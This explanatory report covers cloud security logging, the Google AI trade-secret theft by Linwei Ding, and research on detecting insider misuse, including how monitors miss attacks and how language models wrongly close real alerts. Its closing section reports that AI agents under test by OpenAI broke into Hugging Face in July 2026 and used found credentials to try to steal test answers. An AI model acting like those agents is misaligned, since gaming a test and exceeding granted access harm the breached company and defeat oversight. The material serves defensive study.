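The Board said that charging extra for security logs "should stop", but Microsoft had already begun to change this practice. In July 2023, eight days after disclosing the intrusion, Microsoft announced in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that customers on its standard audit plan would get detailed email access logs and more than 30 other types of log at no extra cost. It also doubled these customers' default log retention to 180 days. CISA's director said the agency had been working with Microsoft for over a year, so the pressure had begun before the theft.

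Microsoft replied to its critics that logs "do not prevent attacks" but help investigators afterwards. A log by itself does not prevent an attack, but the State Department had a rule that raised an alert from its logs, and that alert led Microsoft to cancel the key while the group was still using it. Foley also quotes another analyst, Michael Cherry, who argued that a company gives customers a reason not to trust it when it withholds security information to sell more expensive plans.

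The rollout took until June 2024. In February of that year, CISA announced that federal agencies would get the logs whatever licence they had. Microsoft says premium customers still get longer retention, a year by default and optionally up to ten years. Extending standard retention from 90 to 180 days would have made little difference to Commerce, because 90 days would have covered the whole known intrusion and the department lacked the log entries themselves.

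CISA's playbook explains how to use the new logs, and several details matter to anyone relying on them:

- When a desktop mail program copies a whole folder, the log contains one event for the folder and does not list the messages. An investigator has to assume that the intruder took everything in it.
- If a mailbox generates more than 1,000 of these records in under 24 hours, Microsoft can stop recording them for that mailbox for a day. Fewer than 1% of mailboxes reach the limit, so reaching it is a warning sign in itself.
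- Logs of what users searched for are off by default. Turning them on for a mailbox takes its owner's activity out of the default set that Microsoft manages, so types of event that Microsoft adds later may not start automatically.

The playbook doesn't suggest alert thresholds because the right values depend on the organisation. The State Department had taken years to learn what was normal in its mailboxes, and customers who receive the log for free still have to learn this about their own.

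### The logs Microsoft lost in 2024

Three months after the rollout ended, Microsoft lost security logs belonging to some of its customers. Stewart broke the story in *Microsoft tells customers it lost log data for key security products*. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, a fix for one bug triggered another on 2 September 2024, and some of the programs that upload log data stopped working properly. Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September but took two more weeks to introduce a partial workaround, restarting the programs periodically. It could not recover the lost entries.

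The gaps affected sign-in records, security alerts and Azure Monitor, which gathers logs from other Azure services. Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* lists gaps in some services that lasted until 3 October. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had reversed the change that caused the fault and notified every affected customer, and that the fault was unrelated to any security compromise. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he knew of two customers who had lost data and had not been notified.

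A partial loss of log entries is harder to notice than a total one because some entries keep arriving, so a customer would have to count them to detect the loss. Customers whom Microsoft did not warn could have searched the logs from those weeks, found nothing suspicious and wrongly concluded that nothing had happened.

In Joyce (2024), *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Board member Robert Joyce credited Microsoft with significant effort to improve its basic security. He wrote this in April, before the log loss. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has warned that the State Department risks having incomplete logs until it carries out one of GAO's recommendations.

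### How far the comparison extends to AI data

An AI developer's storage also relies on tokens that a system accepts because the signature is valid. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, also involved forged tokens. One defence is to keep a list of every token issued. The Board found that Google had rebuilt its identity system to do this as far as possible, so that it can check whether it really issued a token. Azure kept no such list for the storage links that exposed Microsoft's research files. A developer that runs its own token service can keep a list, but the Board notes that the check does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's identity system.

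Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and it decided which of its internal logs they could see. An AI developer that rents its storage would depend on its provider in the same way if someone stole the provider's keys. The Board recommended that every provider log all access to customers' business data, including access by the provider's own staff, and give customers those logs free for at least six months. Given Amazon's and Google's defaults for storage reads, this part of the recommendation remains unfulfilled for the data that AI developers most need to protect.

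State's method of detection is harder to apply to training data. Microsoft may pause its email log at 1,000 records, while one pass over the 500 million small files in the earlier costing example would produce 500 million read events. The list of normal applications would also change more often, because government staff read mail with a handful of programs, while researchers write new scripts all the time and AI agents write more. A rule that flagged every unfamiliar program would soon produce more alerts than anyone could investigate.

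Checkpoints are much more like mailboxes. Few programs have a legitimate reason to read a finished model, perhaps only an evaluation job, a backup and the service that runs the model for users. A developer could list them as the State Department listed its mail programs.

The larger difference is how quickly an alert must arrive to be useful. Spies who read email want continued access, so an alert after two days still cut off weeks of future access. Someone stealing a model needs to succeed only once. At 10 gigabits per second, the 2.5-terabyte checkpoint from the earlier example would take about 33 minutes to copy, so an alert as quick as State's would arrive long after the copy was complete. To stop the theft, the developer would need an automatic control, such as a cap on how much data any one identity can send out of the cluster.

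## The Google engineer who copied AI trade secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied the company's AI trade secrets using his own account and his Google-issued laptop. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, he uploaded 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Google discovered the uploads only at the end of December 2023, after someone outside the company reported that Ding was running a startup in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026, and he is appealing.

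### What he could read and what he took

Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, where thousands of chips work together to train AI models. His job was to get efficient performance from graphics processing units (GPUs), which are chips Google buys from another company. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his duties entitled him to read confidential material about the data centres' hardware, their software and the AI models they supported.

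The indictment sorts the trade secrets into seven categories. Three concern the tensor processing unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip, and range from its internal specifications to the software that distributes work across many TPUs. Two cover Google's GPU machines and their software, and two cover a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. None covers model weights or training data. At trial, prosecutors relied on 105 documents that they said contained trade secrets.

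The 14,000 pages would fit on a memory stick, and Ding spread his uploads over almost a year, so the number of bytes sent would not stand out as it would for someone copying the 2.5-terabyte checkpoint from the earlier example. The Wire China, a news magazine that covered the trial, reports testimony that he copied the material in a way that removed the identifying details Google's monitoring software relied on.

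He uploaded the first 129 files on 21 May 2022. That month he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing technology company. In June, Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer. By the end of May 2023 he had left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either job.

### The controls Google already had

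Google logged its employees' network activity, including file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and a separate system monitored certain transfers for possible leaks. Google identified every device before allowing it to connect. It also gathered badge scans, login records and network addresses in one database, where automated tools and human analysts looked for signs of misuse. If someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another, the database was supposed to produce an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team. Google also automatically limited network access for employees travelling to certain countries, including China.

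Security staff testified that the software tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day, and that another system captured about three trillion data points a day on employees' activity. At six million events a day, Ding's first 129 uploads would have been about one in every 46,500 transfers that day. Nobody could have found them by reading the log, so Google needed a rule to pick them out. Its rule depended on details that Ding's copies lacked.

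### How Google found out

Google's systems recorded most of what it later needed to know, but investigators acted on some of those records much sooner than others.

| What Google recorded | Date of the event | When Google acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads of 1,255 documents | May 2022 to May 2023 | About 29 December 2023 |
| Upload of 66 more files | About 2 December 2023 | By 8 December |
| Scans of Ding's badge in California while he was in China | 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 | About 29 December |
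| Deletion of thousands of files from his laptop | 29 December 2023 | Google locked the laptop about half an hour later |

The 66 files first drew attention to Ding, but not because of the chip designs. Some contained information about Google employees, so investigators suspected that he was about to leave and recruit his colleagues. On 8 December, the investigator Bradley Fuller questioned him by video. Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted every copy of Google's non-public information, and Fuller closed the case.

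The call took place at 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. in China, where Ding was looking for investors. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. That day, Ding's former intern scanned Ding's badge at a Google building, as he had asked her to do while he was away. A badge is effectively a bearer token because the door opens for whoever holds it. The laptop's network address should have shown that Ding was in China, but according to The Wire China, Google failed to flag the mismatch.

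Google already had logs of the earlier uploads when Fuller closed the case. It found the uploads three weeks later by searching Ding's network history, and the same search on 8 December would probably have found them. During the delay, in the two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. He also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

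Late on 28 December, Google learned from outside the company that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing a month earlier. It suspended his network access within about an hour. Google then searched his history, and investigators watched security-camera footage showing someone else using his badge.

The dwell time, from the first upload to its discovery, was about 587 days. Google could reconstruct the copying because it still had the logs. If it had kept them for only 180 days, as Microsoft now does for its standard customers, the oldest entry on 29 December would have dated from early July 2023, two months after the last of the 1,255 uploads.

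Ding's laptop still worked after Google suspended his account. He came to the office the next morning and, after several failed attempts to log in, deleted thousands of the copied files from it. Google locked the laptop about half an hour later. The deletion did little to help him, because Google's logs recorded it and the FBI found more than 1,000 confidential files in his personal cloud account after obtaining a warrant. If he had kept his only copies on the laptop, the delay between suspending the account and locking it could have mattered much more.

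Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called Google's handling of the insider threat "horrific". This criticism seems harsh for the 2022 uploads, which were hard to find among millions of transfers, but it is easier to defend for December 2023, when Google had a named suspect, an unexplained upload and a complete log to search.

### What the logs could prove in court

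The jury took about three hours to find Ding guilty on all 14 counts. Seven were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The logs established when he had uploaded the files, and prosecutors compared those dates with his business dealings. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), they argued that he took more documents when investors asked for more technical detail. His copying method had helped him escape notice, but jurors later said that both the method and the kind of information he took had persuaded them, according to Miller's *US jurors convict former Google engineer based on data taken* (2026).

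The logs were much weaker evidence of what he meant to do with the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the alleged trade secrets to anyone, or even opened his notes after uploading them. To show his purpose, they used his messages and his pitches to investors, including a slide in which he proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage, partly because the evidence of his interest in working with Chinese state bodies came from late 2023, months after the uploads. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found that by then Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Prosecutors had also pointed to the downloads in December 2023, by which time Ding was seeking to work with those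 bodies. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, the judge doubted at a June hearing that moving files Ding had already stolen could be the same crime again.

Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. On 1 September 2026, he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's (2026) *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He also imposed a fine, which Miller reports as $2,500 and Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports as $25,000. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. In October, the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

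A company can also sue, as the AI developer xAI did in 2025 when it accused its former engineer Xuechen Li of taking trade secrets. A civil claimant only has to show that its claims are more likely true than not, whereas prosecutors had to prove Ding's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But it cannot obtain a search warrant, so it relies even more on its own logs, at least until a court orders the former employee to hand over devices and accounts.

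### Whether Google had protected its secrets

Ding's lawyers conceded that he had taken notes and started a company in China. They said the notes were meant to help him remember his work, and that being a bad employee was not a crime. Their main legal argument was that the documents were not trade secrets. Information is a trade secret only if it is secret, it is valuable because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it.

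The defence disputed all three points. Google had published some of the technology in patents. More than 160,000 people at the company could open many of the 105 documents, some of which had no confidentiality notice, while other material that was harmless, such as a cartoon, was marked confidential. As for value, Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that the defence lawyer Lora Krsulich compared each document to one piece of a complex puzzle. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could replicate even part of Google's system from the documents. The prosecution's experts testified that the documents would let a competitor skip much of the design work.

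The jury sided with the prosecution, but the defense's argument about protection still matters for detection. The indictment describes the trade secrets as restricted to employees whose duties related to them. If 160,000 people could open a document, that restriction was very loose, and one more person opening it was hardly suspicious. Inconsistent labels create a similar problem, because monitoring software that searches for the word "confidential" will miss an unmarked chip design and flag a cartoon that carries the label.

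### Why trusted staff are harder to spot

The State Department caught the email thieves because an unfamiliar application was opening its mailboxes. A thief using a stolen credential often leaves similar signs, such as a new machine, an odd location or an interest in files that the credential's owner never uses. Ding used his own account and laptop, and opened the kinds of files he usually opened. He had taken a lot of notes since his first day at Google, so even the copying looked much like his usual work. The main clues were where the files went, how many he had taken over the year and, in December, where he was. Statistical tools that learn each employee's habits may help find such patterns, but they can miss an employee who has always copied a lot.

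Questioning an account's owner is also less useful when the owner is the suspect. If investigators suspect a stolen credential, they can simply ask its owner whether the activity was theirs, and an honest owner will say no. When Fuller asked Ding about the 66 files, Ding admitted uploading them and gave an innocent explanation. To disprove it, Google would have had to look beyond the upload that prompted the inquiry.

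Responding to a suspected insider is also harder than responding to a stolen key. A company can revoke a key within minutes with little disruption to its owner, who gets a new one. Suspending an employee means accusing a colleague, perhaps wrongly, so investigators have reason to wait for stronger evidence while the employee still has access.

### Narrower access and checks on leavers

Narrower access would have reduced what Ding could take. An engineer who works on GPU software may have little need for the internal specifications of a TPU, although The Wire China reports that Ding worked with both chips. Limits based on his job could not have protected the documents he used every day. OpenAI requires a second person to approve access to storage containing model weights. The same rule for design documents would heavily burden engineers, who consult them all the time, but it may be practical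 for a small set of the most valuable specifications.

Reviewing the activity of departing staff takes less work because it covers fewer people. It suits cases like that of Anthony Levandowski, who worked on Google's self-driving cars. Prosecutors said he "took a trade secret on his way out the door", according to the US Department of Justice. But Ding's main uploads ended almost eight months before he resigned. A review of his last 90 days would have found the 66 files, which Google already knew about, and missed the 1,255 documents. The review therefore needs to go back as far as the logs do, at least for people who had access to the most valuable material.

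Google could also have restricted his access when he resigned. Two days later, he could still log in and tried to open a large number of internal documents, some of which the system blocked. Cutting off sensitive access on the day someone gives notice would prevent this, though it would make the handover more awkward. But it would not stop earlier copying, and an employee who knows the policy can take the files before resigning. Because waiting for a resignation is sometimes too late, an unexplained transfer to a personal account should be enough to prompt a full review.

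### The objection from privacy and research

Close monitoring mostly affects honest people. If a rule wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, it would produce 160 false alarms a day among 160,000 people, and each could lead a stranger to examine an employee's files. Those files may be personal. Ding's notes on his work laptop included a summary of a self-help book and advice to himself about communicating better, and software that searched notes for chip designs would have searched those too.

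Suspicion may also fall unevenly. The US government ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, in 2022 after a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. Chhabria said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if the case had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. A rule that treats travel to China as a warning sign will mostly flag people visiting their families. The contradiction between Ding's badge and laptop records was much better evidence than the trip itself.

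Engineers solve problems faster when they can look up how another team's machines behave, and they take notes to remember what they learned. They may stop doing both if they expect an investigation whenever they copy a paragraph. Nobody at the trial measured the harm this does to research, but a developer that tightly restricts access to its documentation will suffer it every day, even if no employee is stealing.

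These objections are strongest against constant inspection of everyone's files and weaker against a search of one person's history after a specific alert. Google needed such a search on 8 December and had already collected the logs for it. A developer could require investigators to record their reason for each search and get approval from someone outside the employee's management.

It could also avoid using security records for routine personnel management. According to The Wire China, the intern testified that employees fairly often scanned one another's badges after Google began requiring office attendance again in 2023. Most presumably only wanted to meet the attendance rules, but each of these scans added a false location to the records Google used to catch intruders.

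## Tests of automated detection on insider-activity logs

Researchers have built many detectors to pick a few suspicious events out of millions, which Google's monitoring failed to do with Ding's uploads. Some researchers report catching more than 90% of malicious events, but many of these results come from the simulated logs of one invented company. Detectors have found much less on real organisations' logs.

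### Four ways to turn a log into alerts

The simplest method is a fixed rule, such as an alert whenever a program outside an approved list reads a finished checkpoint. Rules are easy to explain and check, but someone has to anticipate the misuse and keep the list up to date.

A baseline is a description of one identity's normal behaviour, which software learns from past log entries. If an account has spent six months reading only checkpoints' metadata, such as their sizes and dates, and then downloads a whole checkpoint, the change is worth asking about even though the account's permissions always allowed it. *Graph Neural Network Based Adaptive Threat Detection* (2025) reports that AWS GuardDuty and Azure Defender score activity against past access patterns in this way, and that their closed designs make the scores hard to interpret.

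Peer comparison compares an identity's activity with that of others who do similar work. If a researcher on a speech team opens a coding model's checkpoint that only the coding team has ever read, the access is unusual even if the researcher joined last week and has no history. The same comparison can also clear people of suspicion. A researcher's first read of a new dataset is unusual compared with their own history, but much less so if five teammates opened it that morning.

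Decoy credentials and files can detect misuse without a model of normal behaviour. A developer could create a bucket named after an unreleased model, fill it with worthless files and raise an alert on any request to it. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a decoy bucket on AWS. Listing the bucket and fetching two files can produce eight or more CloudTrail entries, so the system groups entries that share a network address, key, identity and bucket. It closes the group after 15 minutes without activity, and the analyst gets one alert with the events in order. A backup job that copies every bucket, or an AI agent told to tidy up the storage, could still cause a false alarm. A decoy also cannot detect someone who reads only real files. In 2026, OpenAI was planning tripwires for its own research environment.

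### An invented company with 70 insiders

Companies rarely publish logs of employee behaviour, so researchers mostly use Carnegie Mellon University's simulated CERT insider-threat dataset. It covers a fictional organisation from January 2010 to June 2011 and comes in several releases. *Insight-LLM* (2025) gives the sizes of the two releases that appear most often below.

| | Release r4.2 | Release r5.2 |
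|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Malicious insiders | 70 | 99 |
| Logged activities | 32,770,222 | 79,856,664 |
| Malicious activities | 7,316 | 10,306 |
| Malicious share | about 1 in 4,500 | about 1 in 7,700 |

The logs cover logins, removable drives, files, email and web browsing, but not requests to cloud storage. Release r5.2 has four scenarios: a data leak, two kinds of intellectual property theft and sabotage of computer systems. It also has a log of employees opening decoy files. Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, left this log out on the grounds that it does not represent genuine user activity. Including it would have allowed a direct comparison between decoys and the other methods.

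*Audit-LLM* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to use language models, divided the work among several agents running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. One agent broke the audit into smaller questions, such as whether a user had logged in more often than usual. Another wrote short programs to answer them from the full log, which was too long for the model to read. Two more agents each reached a verdict and debated any disagreement. On r4.2, the system detected 95.8% of malicious cases and wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless ones. When the researchers removed the step-by-step reasoning, those figures worsened to 71.2% and 29.2%. Removing only the debate made much less difference.

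Alghamdi and colleagues used open models and gave them no labelled examples. One model rates ten consecutive events at a time on 17 indicators, such as activity outside normal hours or use of a USB drive. Another uses these ratings, in order, to classify groups of events as malicious or not. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) with recall (the share of malicious events found). On r5.2, their best version scored 11.4 percentage points higher than the previous best language-model system, which caught every malicious event but raised many false alarms. Providing similar past events from the same user mainly helped the weaker of the two models they tried.

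A detector can also give employees high scores because they are unusual people, whatever they did that day. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, trained a model on written summaries of innocent employees' days and scored each new day by how badly the model predicted its summary. The summaries included facts about the employee, such as a simulated personality profile. A randomly chosen day of misuse scored higher than a randomly chosen normal day 66.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Counting only the text about behaviour raised this to 84.3%. An employer worried about suspicion falling unevenly would want to check whether personal facts affect the scores before anyone acted on an alert.

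### Why these scores are too high

Malicious events are far more common in the tests than in the dataset, and they are rarer still in a real company. Alghamdi and colleagues tested 9,571 groups of events, all from the timelines of the 99 insiders, and 46% of the groups were malicious. They acknowledge that their precision figures reflect this mixture. Audit-LLM's published rates, including a precision of 94.3%, imply that nearly two in five of its test cases were malicious. If its error rates held for every entry in r4.2, it would raise about 7,000 true alerts and 1.2 million false ones, and its precision would fall to 0.6%.

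Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even less informative. Audit-LLM's accuracy was 96.1%, but a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.98% of the entries in r4.2 correctly.

CERT's innocent employees are also too predictable, because its designers generated their behaviour by random sampling under fixed assumptions. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), a paper written mostly by Google employees, says that real employees are far more varied, so a false-alarm rate measured on CERT is likely to be too low. Comparisons with newer simulations also suggest that CERT is easy. According to *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026), existing detectors average an F1 score of 0.99 on CERT but 0.83 on ChimeraLog, which has 15 types of insider attack. CERT's releases differ in difficulty, however. The best result Flynt knew of on release r6.2 was 0.894, from a language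 model fine-tuned on user behaviour.

Knowing the test scenarios also makes detection easier. In one of Audit-LLM's sample answers, the system classified a user as malicious because they had visited WikiLeaks. Ding used an ordinary cloud account, which a check for disreputable websites would not have flagged.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tests detection in a simulated company modelled on public descriptions of Google, with 200 people, 35 types of log and 26 types of attack. Some of the attacks involve model weights, such as a personal job that loads a production checkpoint. Canale tuned the detection rules when only 16 of the attack types existed and wrote the other ten afterwards. The complete system detected 88% of the attacks of the original 16 types and 17% of those of the ten new types. The rules and the simulated company were the same in both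 cases, so the drop fairly indicates how much a detector's results can depend on its designer's knowledge of the test.

### One theft in ten million sessions

Even an excellent detector struggles when misuse is rare. Suppose a developer's storage handles a million sessions a day, and one session every ten days is malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, which is much better than Audit-LLM's performance on CERT. Each day it produces:

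False alerts: 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

True alerts: 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099

About one alert in 10,000 is true. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the roughly 1,000 alerts a day would occupy 21 analysts full time. They would see a real theft about once every ten days and might well dismiss it out of habit. Ignoring how rare real thefts are is known as the base-rate fallacy. Reducing false alarms would help far more than improving the detection rate, since catching every theft would add only one more true alert every 1,000 days.

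One way to reduce it is to require a second signal. Suppose the developer has another detector with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's, and raises an alert only when both fire:

False alerts: 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1

True alerts: 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.098

About one alert in eleven is now true, and one analyst could check them all in a morning, but the developer misses 2% of thefts instead of 1%.

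The improvement depends on the detectors' false alarms being independent, meaning that a harmless session that sets off one detector is no more likely than any other to set off the second. Real signals often share a cause. A researcher at a conference abroad may connect from a new network, at an odd hour and on a borrowed laptop, which would trigger three warnings. If the second detector fires on 20% of the harmless sessions that set off the first, 200 false alerts a day remain, and only about one in 2,000 alerts is true. If it fires on all of them, it removes no false alerts. The most useful second signal therefore comes from an unrelated source, such as a scheduler record showing that the job was not running when its account read the checkpoint.

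On r4.2, *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports that requiring corroborating evidence cut false alarms from 79.72 to 6.32 a day. That is a thirteenfold improvement and a valuable one, though far from the thousandfold gain in the idealised example. (The study mistakenly describes CERT as real company data.)

### How software combines weak signals

Strict agreement between two detectors is only one option. Canale's system keeps a running risk score, r, for each person, device and account. When a new signal of weight w arrives, the score becomes:

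1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Two signals of weight 0.5 give a risk of 0.75, enough to pass the system's alert threshold of 0.7. The risk formula treats signals as independent, so two warnings with the same cause raise the risk too much. The system partly compensates by discounting rules that fire often. It divides a signal's strength by 1 + f/10, where f is the number of times the rule fires per day. A signal of strength 0.9 has a weight of 0.82 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.09 if it fires 90 times.

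Canale compared methods by the share of attacks they found while raising no more than ten false alarms a day. Simple matching against known suspicious patterns found 73% of attacks at 4,640 false alarms a day, but none within the limit of ten. Combining signals and slightly discounting rules that fired often found 10% within the limit, and a stronger discount found 49%. The figure reached 71% with carefully tuned rules and with risk also passed between linked identities, such as a person and their laptop.

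The links matter most for attacks that leave traces in several systems. When Canale removed the links but kept the same signals, the share of such attacks found within the limit fell from 81% to 62%. The links also depend on accurate records. Without the inventory of who owns each device, the system treated a person's laptop and account as unrelated, and an untuned version raised 64% more false alarms.

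The score also has to decay over time so that harmless anomalies don't accumulate. Canale halves it every six hours. In a separate test, lengthening the half-life from one hour to 24 raised false alarms from 9.7 to 120 a day. A short half-life works well for detecting an intruder who moves quickly through several systems but poorly for detecting someone as slow as Ding, so a developer also needs checks that add up weeks or months of transfers.

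A detection rule that requires two kinds of evidence can miss some misuse entirely. One of the three insiders in Flynt's simulated company is careless rather than malicious and leaves a password in shared code. This produces only one kind of evidence, so such a rule will always miss it. Flynt concludes that the threshold should depend on the type of threat. For a leaked signing key, one good signal is surely enough to justify an investigation.

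### What happened on real logs

The most informative real-world test comes from Google, which has used a detector called Facade since 2018. Facade compares what an employee opens with what their colleagues work on. It represents each employee by the people they meet, review code with and share managers with, and each file by the people who have opened it before. Kantchelian et al. trained it by assuming that nearly all past activity was innocent and making artificial anomalies that paired one employee's action with another employee's colleagues.

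They prove that, under certain conditions, this training teaches the system to rank events by a ratio called lift:

P(action given the person's context) ÷ P(action)

The lower the ratio, the more suspicious the event. Suppose a certain checkpoint accounts for one in 10,000 accesses across the company. If it accounts for one in 100 accesses by the team that trains the model, the lift is 100, and the team's accesses are no cause for concern. If it accounts for one in a million accesses by the sales team, the lift is 0.01, and a salesperson who opens the checkpoint gets a high suspicion score. A rarely opened file therefore raises no suspicion when the team that works with it opens it.

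Fifteen Google employees spent two weeks posing as insiders and looking for sensitive material outside their normal work. Their targets included AI research, such as source code and model weights. They left about 1,000 relevant events among the normal activity of more than 100,000 employees. The detection system, Facade, ranked people by their most suspicious recent activity. If analysts had checked the top ten each day, they would have found three or four of the 15. The researchers assumed that an analyst who checked an attacker would recognise the attack, so the true figure might be lower.

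This is a good result for ten checks a day in such a large company, but 11 or 12 of the 15 would still have gone undetected. The test favoured Facade because the volunteers had to look outside their usual area. Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade cannot detect someone who misuses files directly related to their own job, and that Google relies on other defences for that. Facade was in service throughout the time Ding was copying files he was entitled to read.

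In *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (2026), Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues at the security company CrowdStrike used 60 days of real CloudTrail logs from five organisations to train and test a detector. The detector learned which accounts normally used which resources, and they tested it on roughly the last three days of logs. It raised 1,066 alerts, compared with 3,358 from a set of hand-written rules. A security expert judged 88% of the detector's alerts harmless, compared with 98% of those from the rules. The detector found ten events of medium or higher risk, compared with one found by the rules.

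Several of the ten involved people changing or deleting logging policies through a web browser. Nobody reviewed the events that neither method flagged, so the number of missed attacks is unknown. The model would also be of limited use for protecting checkpoints because it records which bucket an account used but not the file names. It could not distinguish a routine read of a small settings file from a read of the weights in the same bucket.

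Results were worse on a public dataset from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which contains 58 days of real login and network records, including activity by a team hired to imitate intruders. Canale's baselines flagged 32,000 first-time combinations of user and machine a day, because legitimate users often log in to new machines. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, the detectors found the hired team only once. The data came from a single kind of log, so the detectors had little to correlate.

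Other researchers have reported better results on the same data, but readers should be careful with them. In *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, Larroche (2026), of France's national cybersecurity agency, found that one team had removed a random selection of innocent users from the data and another had kept only users whose accounts were compromised. Removing innocent users reduces false alarms, but a defender could not do this without already knowing which accounts the intruder had taken over.

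### Letting a language model close alerts

Language models can also sort alerts that other software has raised, as they did at Hugging Face in 2026. *RedChronos* (2025) describes a system at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu that reduced the number of log samples security staff had to analyse by about 90%, which is useful only if the discarded samples are harmless.

Canale tested this in the simulated company, where the real attacks were known. Two versions of Google's Gemini each removed about 90% of the false alarms they reviewed, but they also closed so many genuine alerts that 31% to 44% of the attacks already detected disappeared from the analysts' queue. In a revised system, the most serious alerts went straight to people, and the model could close the rest only when its stated confidence was high. This cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day in the first three simulations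 without losing an attack, but the model lost four attacks in three new simulations.

Models can also attribute an attack to the wrong person. In one of Flynt's scenarios, an attacker tricks an employee over the phone and then logs in to the employee's account, so the log records the attacker's actions under the employee's name. Some of the ten models tested classified the employee as a victim, while others detected the attack but classified the employee as the culprit.

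### Why training jobs and AI agents are harder to judge

A training job may read millions of files in a night, which would be alarming from a person. Once the baseline includes the job's history, heavy reading at any hour counts as normal for its account, so a thief using that account may look normal too. When the job first runs, it has no history, and its legitimate reading can look like theft.

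Accounting for the time of day helps detectors monitor jobs that run on a regular schedule. Canale's simulation included 39 thefts that were visible only as unusual volume in one log, such as a surge in copying between data centres. Every detector missed them within the ten-alarm limit until Canale added a separate baseline for each identity, table and hour of the day. The new baselines caught 29 of the 39 with no extra false alarms. A version that ignored the hour raised alerts about nightly backups and missed 12 of the 14 copying surges. Canale designed the fix after seeing the failures, so the 29 is probably optimistic. Hourly baselines are also better suited to a backup that runs at 2 a.m. every night than to a training run that starts whenever enough processors are free.

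A training run's written specification may be a better guide to what the run should read than its past activity. The specification should list the datasets the run needs, and the developer can look up their sizes. The developer could then raise an alert if the job opened a bucket outside the list or read far more than expected. If an evaluation job needs one copy of the 2.5-terabyte checkpoint from the earlier example but reads 5 terabytes, it has either repeated its work or read something else.

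AI agents often lack such a specification because their work depends on their latest instructions. At a researcher's request, an agent might summarise error messages in the morning and compare 40 checkpoints in the afternoon. Facade does not cover agents or service accounts, which have no meetings, code reviews or managers from which to infer their colleagues. Kantchelian and colleagues say it is an open question how to describe them. In Canale's simulation, the best method for detecting attacks involving people found 81% of them, and the best method for attacks involving software identities found 58%. Both methods raised far more than ten false alarms a day.

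Agents may also make people harder to monitor. Many of the most serious alerts in the CrowdStrike study came from human accounts doing administrative work by hand, which stood out against routine automated activity. Such work would be harder to pick out if agents also typed commands like a person, at all hours and under their users' names. Agents also add to the volume of logged activity, which can make attacks harder to detect. When Canale multiplied the simulated company's people and traffic by ten, the share of attacks that one of the better detectors found within the ten-alarm limit fell from 62% to 32%.

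A developer could give each agent task its own identity and record who assigned it. That would solve much of the attribution problem, but every identity would then be new and have no baseline. The detector would have to compare each task with similar earlier tasks, and someone would have to decide which tasks count as similar.

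## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the hosting company Hugging Face and spent about two and a half days inside its systems. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability, and both companies concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. Once inside, the agents mostly used valid credentials they found along the way. Hugging Face's monitoring detected signs of the intrusion but did not alert the on-call staff when it should have.

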